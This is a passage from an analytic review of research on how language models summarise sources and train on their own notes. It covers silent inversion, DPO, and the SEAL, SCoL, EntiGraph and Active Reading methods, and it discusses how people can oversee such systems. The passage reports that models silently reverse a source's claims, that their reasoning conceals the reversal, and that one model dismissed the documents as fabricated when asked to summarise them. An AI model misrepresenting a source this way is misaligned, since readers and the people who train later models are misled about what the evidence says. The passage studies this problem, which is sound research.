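The gap averaged 30.7 points on the 386 safety pairs and 16.8 on the 248 pairs about facts and mathematics. On the 306 subjective pairs, which covered politics, history and open scientific questions, it averaged −0.4 and stayed between −3.9 and 2.6 for every checkpoint. The researchers attribute this to models having no confident beliefs on subjective topics. That fits a question like whether the multiverse is proper science, but the subjective group also includes the claim that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated for political purposes, which most models would presumably reject.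 The researchers assigned beliefs by type of claim, apparently without asking each model, so their explanation is untested.

The larger model had the larger gap in all five families that the researchers tested at two sizes. The table gives the FaithGap of each family's final version, in percentage points, with and without an instruction to reason step by step before summarising.

| Family (sizes) | Smaller, direct | Smaller, reasoning | Larger, direct | Larger, reasoning |
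|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 7.2 | 12.4 | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Tulu 3 (8B, 70B) | 23.2 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| OLMo 3 (7B, 32B) | 11.6 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 (12B, 27B) | 10.7 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 16.6 |
| Aya Expanse (8B, 32B) | 14.3 | 15.6 | 21.1 | 29.8 |

A larger model has probably learned more, so more sources can contradict what it has learned, but size alone does not produce a large gap. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 70B version of Tulu 3 had a slightly smaller gap than the 8B version (4.2 against 6.3). DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than both, had a gap of 15.8. The researchers' generalization that better models are less faithful is therefore too simple.

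### Reasoning before summarising

Reasoning widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. The clearest exceptions were the four preference-trained Tulu 3 checkpoints, whose gaps narrowed by 1.2 to 5.1 points. Reasoning also made Tulu 3 70B's failures easier to see, reducing its rate of silent inversion on the conflicting safety documents from 46.9% to 22.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap hardly changed (32.1 points), but only because its faithfulness fell on both versions, to 10.3% on conflicting documents and 42.4% on agreeing ones. It often concluded in its reasoning that a document was fabricated, and it described even true claims as parody or a thought experiment. The documents were fabricated, so this suspicion was not absurd, but the model's task was to summarise them.

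A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal that it has reversed a source's claim. In one example, the source claimed that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. In its reasoning, GPT-4o went through the study's design and then stated that the results showed no evidence for the claim, without mentioning that this reversed the source.

### Where silent inversion comes from

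After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3 goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

L = − log σ( β [ log (π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log (π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't refer to a source document, so training on a pair encourages faithfulness only if the preferred answer is the more faithful one.

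The next table shows, in percentages, what Tulu 3 70B did with the conflicting safety documents before and after DPO. The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

| Kind of summary | Before, with system prompt | After, with system prompt | Before, without | After, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9 | 36.3 | 90.4 | 44.0 |
| Added hedging | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Editorial label | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
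| Appended correction | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Silent inversion | 6.2 | 46.9 | 3.9 | 27.2 |

With the system prompt, silent inversions rose from 24 of the 386 documents to 181. Hedging increased too, and silent inversion was already the most common failure under this prompt before DPO, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have revealed the change. The rate also depends heavily on the system prompt. Removing that one line cut silent inversions to 27.2% and more than doubled the editorial labels, but the overall FaithGap fell only from 31.2 to 27.9.

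One proposed explanation is that the preference pairs mark faithful summaries of harmful sources as the worse answer, and the model generalises from those pairs. The evidence for this is mixed. A reward model trained for Tulu 3 preferred the faithful answer in 78.6% of safety comparisons, well below the 97.4% on subjective topics but still a majority. On false factual claims, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, it preferred the faithful answer only 23.1% of the time.

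The researchers also trained their own 8B models with and without safety data. After DPO, the models trained without it had a smaller gap on safety documents (32.9 points, down from 40.4) and a larger one on facts and mathematics (25.0, up from 20.8). Safety training therefore contributes to the gap on safety documents, but about four fifths of that gap remained without it. Much of what the researchers call "alignment-induced" unfaithfulness may come from ordinary training to give correct answers.

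Changing the pairs had a larger effect. The researchers repeated the DPO stage for Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting source. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not test whether the model also became less safe or less capable.

Instructing a model takes less work than retraining it, but the effect is less predictable. An instruction to report only what the document states raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on conflicting sources from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 66.7% to 75.5%. Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, because the instruction also banned the separate disclaimers that had let it report a claim while disagreeing with it.

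### Real posts and obscure facts

Silent inversion almost disappeared when the researchers used real text. They had seven models summarise 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, with and without reasoning, and found two silent inversions in 4,592 responses. When asked directly, the models were still unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts, mostly through added hedging. These posts had no true counterparts for comparison, so the models might have hedged just as often when summarising accurate posts in the same style.

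Models may also follow a source more closely when they know little about its subject. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Swapping in false names, places or dates lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model could sort the facts into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time, so it often had no basis for disagreement. One of the few overt conflicts involved a famous event, the Battle of White Mountain. The data dated it to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

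How a source presents a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models follow their own knowledge more often when a passage is less plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an earlier question-answering study in which models accepted fluent contrary evidence 96% of the time. The inversions in Zahraei and colleagues' study are therefore probably most relevant to forceful statements that a model has strong reasons to reject, and the rates from the templates are not an estimate for ordinary web text.

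### Could the judge have created the gap?

Qwen-2.5 32B sorted every summary, and it has a known weakness that could inflate the results. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers against deliberately wrong reference answers. On science questions with a random wrong reference, Qwen-2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 45.7%. With a plausible wrong reference, it fell from 91.0% to 74.5%. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. If Qwen-2.5 32B made a similar mistake here, it would mark faithful summaries of false claims as unfaithful.

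Judge errors can't explain most of the gap. The same judge passed 94.3% of the summaries that an early checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B wrote of the conflicting documents, so it wrongly rejected at most 5.7% of them. In a check of 100 summaries, its verdicts on faithfulness matched the majority of five human annotators every time, although all the summaries came from one model.

### How one model can both strengthen and weaken claims

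The changes in these summaries mostly weaken or reverse a claim, whereas Belem and colleagues found that rewriting usually makes claims more certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested in both studies, often made scientific findings sound more certain when rewriting them as news, but it summarized a third of the conflicting documents unfaithfully.

The two results are compatible because the sources were different. Belem and colleagues used published findings. A model has no reason to reject most of these, and many contained a hedge that it could drop. Zahraei and colleagues used conclusions that the documents already presented as confirmed, so a summary could add little certainty. Also, none of their eight kinds covers a claim that became stronger, so a summary that turned "suggests" into "proves" would probably have counted as faithful.

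A model could therefore turn "may reduce pain" into "reduces pain" for a drug it associates with pain relief, and "reduces pain" into "allegedly reduces pain" for a remedy it associates with quackery. Training on summaries with either error would reinforce the model's existing associations. This is an inference from two separate studies, and Belem and colleagues' test of models' stances did not settle it.

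### A filter for falsehoods or for corrections

Silent inversion could be useful to a developer who trains on summaries like these. The inverted summary about infants gives safe advice, and a model trained on it would not learn the dangerous claim. The conflicting claim is false in most of the safety, factual and mathematical pairs, so changing it usually makes the text more accurate.

Even then, the summary adds a new falsehood to the training set, since it misstates what a study found. A model trained on many such summaries could learn the right conclusion but a false picture of the evidence for it. The filter is also unreliable. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often fail to challenge false statements, and challenge them less when they are attributed to a textbook than to a friend.

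The risk is greater when the model is wrong and the source is right. For decades, doctors commonly advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. A model trained only on books from that period would have treated the first studies favouring back-sleeping as mistaken. If its summaries had silently reversed those studies' findings, its successor would have trained on even more support for the old advice, without the evidence that could have corrected it.

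Even a model that is usually right when it disagrees with a source can't safely reverse the source's claims when the summaries will train its successor. Suppose a model disagrees with 100 sources and is right about 95 of them. If it reverses their claims in its summaries, it removes 95 false claims and five true ones. The 95 corrected summaries only repeat what the model already believed. The other five sources were the ones that could have taught its successor something new, and their summaries now state the opposite.

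The test documents give only limited support to the more favourable reading, because the researchers chose claims that models would be right to reject. The tests show that models override false claims, but not what happens when a model is confidently wrong and the source is correct. The closest evidence comes from the agreeing documents, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, after reasoning, also treated true claims as suspect.

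Other benchmarks do include cases where the model is wrong and the source is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names two, ConflictBank and ClashEval, and says that models rely on memory for well-known facts and follow a source when they are less confident. If summarising works the same way, corrections of widely repeated errors are most at risk, since a model is likely to be most confident about what it has read most often.

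## SEAL, a model that writes and trains on its own notes

An error in a summary, such as a dropped hedge or an invented claim, affects a later model only if that model learns it. SEAL, in which a model fine-tunes on its own notes, offers evidence about this learning step. The figures below come from the first version of the paper by Zweiger and colleagues, published in June 2025.

### One passage through the system

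SEAL needs a passage and a set of questions about it.

1. The model receives the passage and an instruction to list implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". The list is the self-edit.
2. A training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the self-edit, together with the passage.
3. The copy answers the questions without seeing the passage.
4. GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, compares each answer with a reference answer. The share of correct answers determines the reward.

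The second step is the inner update. If θ stands for the model's weights and SE for the self-edit, it is

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT is supervised fine-tuning with the usual next-token loss. To save computing time, the program keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter.

The outer loop trains the model to write better notes through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained three copies of the model on each self-edit and averaged the copies' scores. They then fine-tuned the original model to produce the best self-edit for each passage. They ran this process twice, and each round took 750 inner updates and about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

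For passages C_i and self-edits SE_ij, the outer loop changes the weights in the direction

Σ_i Σ_j r_ij ∇ log p_θ(SE_ij | C_i)

The reward r_ij is 1 for the best self-edit for a passage and 0 for the others, so only the best one affects the weight update. The symbol ∇ marks the change in weights that would most increase the probability of a self-edit. The passage appears in this formula only as the prompt, and no term measures whether the self-edit agrees with the passage.

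A misleading self-edit can therefore teach the model a false or overconfident claim about one subject through the inner update. If the outer loop rewards that self-edit, the model can also learn to write similar notes about other subjects.

### How much the notes helped

The passages came from SQuAD, a collection of reading questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 974 questions about 200 passages that it had not seen during the outer loop. In one test, the model learned one passage at a time. In the other, it learned all 200 in one training run, with five self-edits per passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

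| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications, after two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model answer the questions. Implications helped in every case, and the outer loop made them more useful, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

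When Zweiger and colleagues discussed the paper publicly, they took the comparison with GPT-4.1 as a sign that a model can teach itself better than a stronger model can teach it. The single-passage result is weak evidence for this, since the 0.7-point gap is about seven of the 974 questions. The gap is wider with 200 passages, but there GPT-4.1's notes did worse than even the untrained small model's. GPT-4.1 also had no outer loop to adapt its notes to the test.

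The choice of prompt mattered as much as the outer loop. The researchers tried four other prompts in the single-passage test and again measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction | Before the outer loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
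| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list improved the untrained model's results more than two rounds of training did with the original prompt. The paper reports a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points from the outer loop in all cases, but the gain with the long list was only 2.5 points.

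Some of SEAL's improvement in accuracy may come from more training on longer notes, rather than from better notes. In the example the paper prints, the self-edits became more detailed over the rounds. The program treated each line as a separate training text and went through the whole list ten times, so a list with twice as many lines produced twice as many updates.

The researchers also tested SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. In these self-edits, the model chose training settings and ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, instead of writing notes. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5% on eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because this kind of training could solve them. The result doesn't measure faithfulness, because these self-edits don't restate a source.

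### What the reward measures

The following example is constructed, and nobody has run it. It uses the invented nap study of 84 nurses, in which errors fell on three of four wards. Suppose the questions are:

- How long was the nap?
- How many nurses took part?
- What kind of errors did the trial count?
- On how many wards did errors fall?

The model writes four self-edits that differ only in the change shown. For simplicity, each copy trains on the notes but not the passage, and learns the notes perfectly.

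| Self-edit | Change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | 4 of 4 |
| Lost hedge | "May reduce" becomes "reduces" | 4 of 4 |
| Unsupported addition | The nap works "by restoring concentration" | 4 of 4 |
| Lost caveat | The number of nurses is missing | 3 of 4 |

The self-edit without the hedge gets full marks because no question is about how certain the finding is. Including the hedge in a question would not help, because a copy trained on any of the four self-edits could answer "What may a nap reduce?" with "medication errors". The reward does favor keeping the number of nurses, but only because one of the questions is about it.

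In SEAL, the faithful and unhedged versions would have equal expected scores, so chance differences between training runs could decide which one was chosen as the best of five and which one the model learned to imitate. The reward would therefore not correct the tendency that Belem and colleagues measured, in which many models raise certainty more often than they lower it.

Training might strengthen that tendency. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model quickly settled on notes that break a passage into "easily learnable atomic facts". "Naps reduce errors" fits this description better than a sentence with a hedge and the details of a trial. The paper gives no count of hedges, so whether they became rarer over the two rounds is unknown.

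The grading also allows additions. GPT-4.1's instructions were to "ignore style, phrasing, or extra details that do not affect correctness". If the updated model answered "medication errors, because naps restore concentration", the answer would probably pass, since it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.

A different question could give the first two self-edits different scores. If a fifth question asked whether the trial established that naps reduce errors, and the reference answer was that it only suggested they may, the faithful version would get five out of five and the unhedged version four. But with about five questions per passage, most hedges and caveats would still go untested unless the questions targeted them.

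According to VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, co-author Jyo Pari said that SEAL can adapt to any task with a reward that a computer can calculate. That would allow a second reward, for faithfulness, like the one *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* uses for rewriting web text.

### No reported check against the passage

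The June 2025 version reports no check of whether the implications were faithful to their passages. Such a check would need a clear rule for which inferences count as faithful, because implications often go beyond what the passage states and the prompt allows indirect ones. For example, it follows from the nap study that nurses on night shifts can make medication errors, but not that hospitals should schedule naps, which a model might well list too.

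The check is probably worth doing. A list of 30 implications would contain about ten unfaithful lines at the error rate Ding and colleagues found in summaries by Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. SEAL's rate could be much lower or higher, since listing implications is a different task from summarizing and the SQuAD passages are short.

### Forgetting after repeated updates

Zweiger and colleagues also tested whether new notes overwrite old ones. They updated a model on eight passages in a row, using a new self-edit for each, and retested it on the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The individual results have standard errors of about two to four percentage points.

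In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test from eight updates to 100 passages, using the instruction-trained version of the same Qwen model. With SEAL's procedure, accuracy was 13.70% on passages the model had just learned and, at the end, 1.30% on earlier passages. The same model answered 28.17% of the questions correctly without any updates, so the updates had destroyed most of what it already knew about these subjects.

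In both tests, the model worked from an original passage for each update. The tests therefore show how updates interfere with each other, but not how errors grow when a model takes notes on its own notes. They also don't show whether a model that has partly forgotten a passage forgets the hedge before it forgets the claim.

### Choosing where to store the notes

Wang and colleagues' own system, SCoL, is designed to reduce forgetting by changing only part of the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and this one has 28. SCoL prompts the model with a passage and its implications to choose up to ten layers to update. A training program then attaches adapters to those layers, trains the adapters and merges them into the model.

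A SEAL-trained model wrote one set of implications for each passage in advance, and the researchers used the same sets for every method, so the model writes no new notes at this stage. Each training set had up to 30 implications plus the raw passage, a format SCoL took from SEAL.

To teach the model which layers to choose, the researchers had it make ten selections for each passage and tried them all. For the passage at step t, the reward was

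r = A_t − λ/(t − 1) × Σ_s (b_s − A_s)

A_t is the accuracy on the new passage. For each earlier passage s, b_s is the accuracy just after the model learned it and A_s is the accuracy now. The constant λ sets the penalty for forgetting. If λ is 1, a selection that gives 60% accuracy on the new passage but lowers accuracy on the old ones by an average of 10 points has a reward of 0.5. The researchers made the best selection permanent before the next passage arrived. After 50 passages, they trained the starting model to prefer selections with higher rewards, and they ran two such rounds.

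| Method | Just after learning (%) | After all 100 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.17 | 28.17 |
| One training run on all 100 passages | 26.52 | 26.52 |
| SEAL's procedure, one passage after another | 13.70 | 1.30 |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.78 | 20.10 |
| SCoL with no penalty for forgetting | 34.30 | 14.64 |
| SCoL | 35.40 | 20.46 |

The first two methods have the same figure in both columns because the model did not change during the test.

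SCoL retained far more than SEAL's procedure did, and the penalty for forgetting clearly helped. But after 100 passages, SCoL answered fewer questions about the earlier ones than the untouched model did (20.46% against 28.17%). The table therefore supports Wang and colleagues' claim that SCoL improves learning over prompting alone, but not their claim that it also improves retention. The learned selections retained only 0.36 points more than the simple rule of always updating the last ten layers, which is well within SCoL's standard error of 1.3 points.

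SCoL's reward also depends entirely on answers to questions, so it would not detect a lost "may" either unless a question tested for it.

### What keeping the passage can correct

With the passage in the training set, the model may still learn what its notes left out. If the implications omit the fourth ward, the passage still mentions it. The passage also contains the original hedge, but training on notes that omit the hedge may weaken its effect.

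Suppose the passage begins "A 20-minute nap during the night shift may reduce medication errors", and three of the implications begin the same way but continue with "reduces". Wang and colleagues put the passage's title before every text, so the four texts are identical up to that word. If p is the probability that the model gives to "may", and it gives the rest to "reduces", the loss at this point is

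− log p − 3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1/4, so a model that fitted the four texts perfectly would write "may" a quarter of the time. Repeating all the texts ten times would not change the ratio. A real model's earlier training could push the figure up or down.

The passage helps even less when the notes add an unsupported claim. It does not mention concentration, so nothing in it contradicts the claim that naps work by restoring concentration. When the notes reverse a claim, the passage does contradict them, but the training process has no rule that gives the passage priority.

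SEAL's results suggest that including the passage in training would do little to offset flaws in the notes. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy by 0.8 points in the single-passage test, and the same approach with 200 passages lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. The model learned to answer questions mainly from the notes, and it may learn its level of certainty mainly from them too. To find out, researchers would have to train on flawed notes with and without the passage, then ask the model about the flaws. Neither SEAL nor SCoL included this comparison.

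Another option is to reward a model for predicting the source itself. Wang and colleagues did this for long documents that came without questions for each part. The reward for learning a segment c was

log p_θ′(c) − log p_θ(c)

which is the increase in the segment's log-probability after the update, with a separate penalty for forgetting earlier segments. Every word of the source counts here, including its hedges. If an update lowered the probability of "may" from 0.5 to 0.05, the reward would fall by log 10, or about 2.3. That is a small amount in a segment of 2,048 tokens, but the question-based reward might not change at all. A claim that appears only in the notes would still carry no direct penalty.

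In this experiment, the model trained on the documents themselves, not on notes. It answered 42.3% of questions about 40 shorter documents correctly, compared with 38.0% when it had the full text in its prompt. On 20 longer documents, the figures were 37.0% and 35.5%. The samples are small, and the results show only that a model can learn from the source without a rewrite. Nobody seems to have used this reward to choose between self-edits.

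### When the model designs its own notes

SEAL's researchers chose the format of the notes. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the instructions as well. In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates, each with an instruction for creating training text and a few training settings, then applied them all to the same 50 passages. The outer loop rewarded both good templates and good ways of filling them in.

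In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. This version peaked at 45.1% accuracy, while SEAL's "Rewrite" instruction reached 50.3% with the same model. Without the archive, the model's templates did about as well as the weaker "Implications" instruction. The researchers left the passage out of the training text in all conditions so that any gain would come from the notes. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with SEAL's.

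The templates quickly became similar. Cheong and colleagues report that the archive could make the search more robust at first but also speed up this narrowing. SCoL had a related problem when choosing layers. After two extra rounds, one version produced only five distinct layer selections for 100 passages and the other produced 33, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which version was which.

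If a model narrows the kinds of notes it writes, an occasional omission could become a regular one. When it uses many kinds, one may keep a caveat that another drops. If it settles on short factual statements because they help it answer questions, it could lose the same kinds of detail from every passage. This remains a hypothesis, because Cheong and colleagues measured the variety of the templates, not what the notes left out.

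The results for "Rewrite" are more encouraging. It was the best of the instructions Zweiger and colleagues tried, and it does not ask the model to infer anything, so a developer may not have to accept speculative implications to get good scores. But paraphrases can also change how certain a claim sounds, so rewrites would still need checking.

### What a human overseer can inspect

An overseer of a system like SEAL can compare the passage with the self-edit before any weights change. This is the best time to catch an error, because the self-edit is ordinary text and a person or a second model can reject individual lines. The check would add little to SEAL's training time, since testing a single self-edit already takes 30 to 45 seconds. Checking by hand would be harder at scale, because 100 passages with 30 implications each produce 3,000 lines.

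The overseer can also read the questions that determine the reward and mark the parts of the passage they cover. In the nap example, the overseer would see that no question concerns the "may" or the fourth ward, which the perfect score alone would not reveal.

This safeguard is weaker if the model writes the questions. Zweiger and colleagues propose this for passages that have no ready-made questions, with the model drafting them while the passage is still in its context. A model that leaves a hedge out of its notes may also leave it out of its questions. Questions from a person or a different model would be a more independent test.

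The updated model is the hardest part to inspect because the overseer can't read claims from its weights. The overseer can ask it how certain the nap finding is and compare the answer with the one it gave before the update, but this tests only the claims that someone thinks to ask about. Errors also become harder to repair over time because SCoL merges each adapter into the model before the next passage. If the overseer discovers a bad self-edit 50 passages later, all 50 updates since will have built on it. Restoring an earlier copy would remove the error, but also everything the model had learned since.

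## Enlarging a small set of documents for training: EntiGraph and Active Reading

In SEAL, a model wrote a short list of implications for each passage. A developer with a small collection of documents can have a model write much more, hundreds of times the length of the collection. This can help because language models learn facts slowly. A model may need to train on hundreds of different wordings of a fact that an internal report may state only once.

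EntiGraph and Active Reading are two ways of producing that variety. Experiments with them mostly cover the step from summary to trained model. One small check covers the step from source to summary, and no experiments cover later generations.

### How EntiGraph works

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, introduced EntiGraph, which works in three steps.

1. A model reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
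2. The model receives the document again with two or three of the entities, and writes about how they relate in it. It repeats this for many pairs and triplets.
3. A second model continues its pretraining on all these texts, mixed with some ordinary web text so that it forgets less of what it knew.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty entities make 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets. The researchers produced 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, a 350-fold increase.

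The design probably preserves some caveats better than others. In the invented nap study, the entities could be the nap, the night shift, medication errors, the nurses, the hospital and the fourth ward. With six entities, each one appears in a third of the pairs and half of the triplets, so the fourth ward would come up often. The word "may" is not an entity, and the writing model could keep or drop it in each text. The second step also asks for a relation between entities that the source may not connect, such as the nap and the hospital, which could lead the model to add unsupported claims. Nobody has tested whether the design has either of these effects.

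### Better answers than rephrasing gave

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on text GPT-4 Turbo had written from the documents. They then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without showing it the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% before this training to 56.2% after it, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.3% under the same conditions. When Llama was trained on the original documents alone, it scored slightly lower than before training.

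For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly rephrase the documents with three fixed prompts. They stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was already lower than EntiGraph's and rising more slowly. The two methods therefore can't be compared directly at 455 million tokens, although the Active Reading experiments below suggest that more paraphrases would not have closed the gap.

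Yang and colleagues also had the trained models summarise the documents from memory, after some instruction training. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the article. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added important points with only a small increase in false claims. This comes closer than multiple-choice questions to testing whether the trained model is faithful, but a correct main point would probably pass even if the summary dropped its hedge.

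### A model of learning with no room for "may"

Rewriting helps even though it is not supposed to add information, and the researchers explain this with a simplified mathematical model. A table M has a 1 for every pair of entities whose relation the language model knows, and a 0 for every other pair. The source states each relation with probability p. At each step, the writer picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations connects them, the writer records the relation between the first entity and each other entity on the chain. A source that links A to B and B to C thus yields a text that links A to C.

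After t steps, the share of known relations is approximately

p + C (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

C depends on how many pairs a chain can connect. Some pairs appear sooner than others, and μ(k) is the share of pairs that the writer adds at rate aₖ. The curve rises quickly, then slowly, then flattens, and closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens.

In this model, the writer makes no mistakes and a relation is either known or unknown, but real sources often state relations tentatively. Suppose a paper suggests that naps may improve alertness and that alertness may reduce errors. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, and the two are independent, the chain from naps to errors has only a 49% chance of holding. A faithful text would hedge the combined claim more than either of its parts, but the table would mark it with a 1, as a known relation.

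### The check of 150 sentences

In 2024, the researchers read a few of the books, checked some of the text written about them and found no factual errors, but they did not give the size of the sample. Yang (2026) reports a more formal check in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes the earlier work. Members of the research team labelled 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph text as subjective or not, then decided whether the article supported each non-subjective sentence.

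They classed 53.2% of the sentences as subjective, which left about 70 to check. The article supported 94.4% of these (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%), so about four were unsupported. (The published percentages fit a sample of 154 slightly better, with 72 sentences checked and four unsupported.) The thesis calls this "factuality", but the figure measures faithfulness to the article.

Even a perfect result would have left a good deal open. If a share e of the checkable sentences is unsupported, the chance of finding none in a sample of 70 is

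(1 − e)⁷⁰

The chance of finding no errors falls to 5% when the error rate e is 4.2%. Finding none would therefore have been good evidence against a rate above 4.2%, but not against a rate of 1%, at which a sample this size would have no errors about half the time. Using all 150 sentences would give a limit of 2.0%, which is too low because nobody checked the subjective sentences for support.

Even a low error rate would produce many unsupported sentences in a corpus of this size. At an assumed 25 tokens per sentence, the 455 million tokens would contain about 8.5 million checkable sentences. If 1% were unsupported, that would be 85,000 sentences. At the 5.6% rate Yang found, it would be nearly half a million, with a confidence interval of about 120,000 to 950,000.

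The check had no separate category for lost hedges. A strict annotator would reject "naps reduce errors" when the article has "may reduce", while a lenient one might accept it. The check also could not detect omissions, because it started from the new text. A subjective sentence can also misrepresent a source, for instance by attributing to an author an opinion they don't hold.

The documents, mostly stories and journalism, were also an easy test. Yang warns that the writing model may hallucinate more on harder material, such as a complex research paper. Hedges and caveats also matter most in research papers.

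### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph always asks for relations between entities. In Active Reading, the model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as a timeline, an analogy or a self-test, and then applies each one to the document separately. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts for the first step. The general prompt asks for strategies for learning and remembering everything in the document. The task-specific prompt tells the model to prepare for a trivia competition by first writing questions about the document.

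They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each method and tested it without access to the documents. SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions with short answers, and SimpleWikiQA is its subset of 3,449 questions with a Wikipedia page as a reference. FinanceBench asks about company filings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
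|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right document. The results on FinanceBench are less encouraging. The headline figure of 26% covers all the questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning. The untrained model did much better when it could read the filing.

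Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's advantage over paraphrasing to the greater variety of its text. Paraphrases of a document soon became repetitive, and accuracy levelled off as their number grew. The text from every method contained most of the answers to a sample of 100 test questions, and the question-and-answer text contained the most, so coverage does not explain the advantage.

The study's coverage test looked only for answers, but the same kind of test could show how often a hedge or a sample size survives. The study reports no check of whether the generated text was faithful to the source. Unlike the paraphrasing prompt, the Active Reading prompts did not forbid the model from adding material, and a strategy such as drawing analogies almost requires it. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a competing method, criticises Active Reading for lacking an explicit fact-checking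 step and notes that EntiGraph can introduce claims absent from the source.

### One trillion tokens about Wikipedia

When the researchers expanded the training set to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, still under 2% of the encyclopedia, accuracy on SimpleWikiQA fell sharply. A higher learning rate and a much larger share of ordinary pretraining text restored accuracy.

They then applied Active Reading to six million articles and generated one trillion tokens, around 170,000 per article. They trained a model, WikiExpert, on four passes through both this text and a trillion tokens of ordinary data. Its score on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times its size.

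The paper's claim that WikiExpert beats models with hundreds of billions of parameters holds only for SimpleQA. On Natural Questions, a set of more ordinary questions, WikiExpert improved from 29.0% to 31.2%, while the 405B model scored 41.5%. WikiExpert's score also fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on a test of school mathematics and from 48.0% to 39.4% on a programming test. The cause of these declines could be the generated text, or simply so much training on an encyclopedia. A second model trained for as long on ordinary text would have helped to separate the two.

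### Who wrote the training text

The experiments differ in whether a stronger model writes the text. If one does, the trained model may be learning the stronger model's knowledge as well as what is in the documents.

| Experiment | Writer | Model trained | Accuracy on its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, main run | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 56.2% |
| EntiGraph, second run | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Lower than the main run, but above 51.3% |
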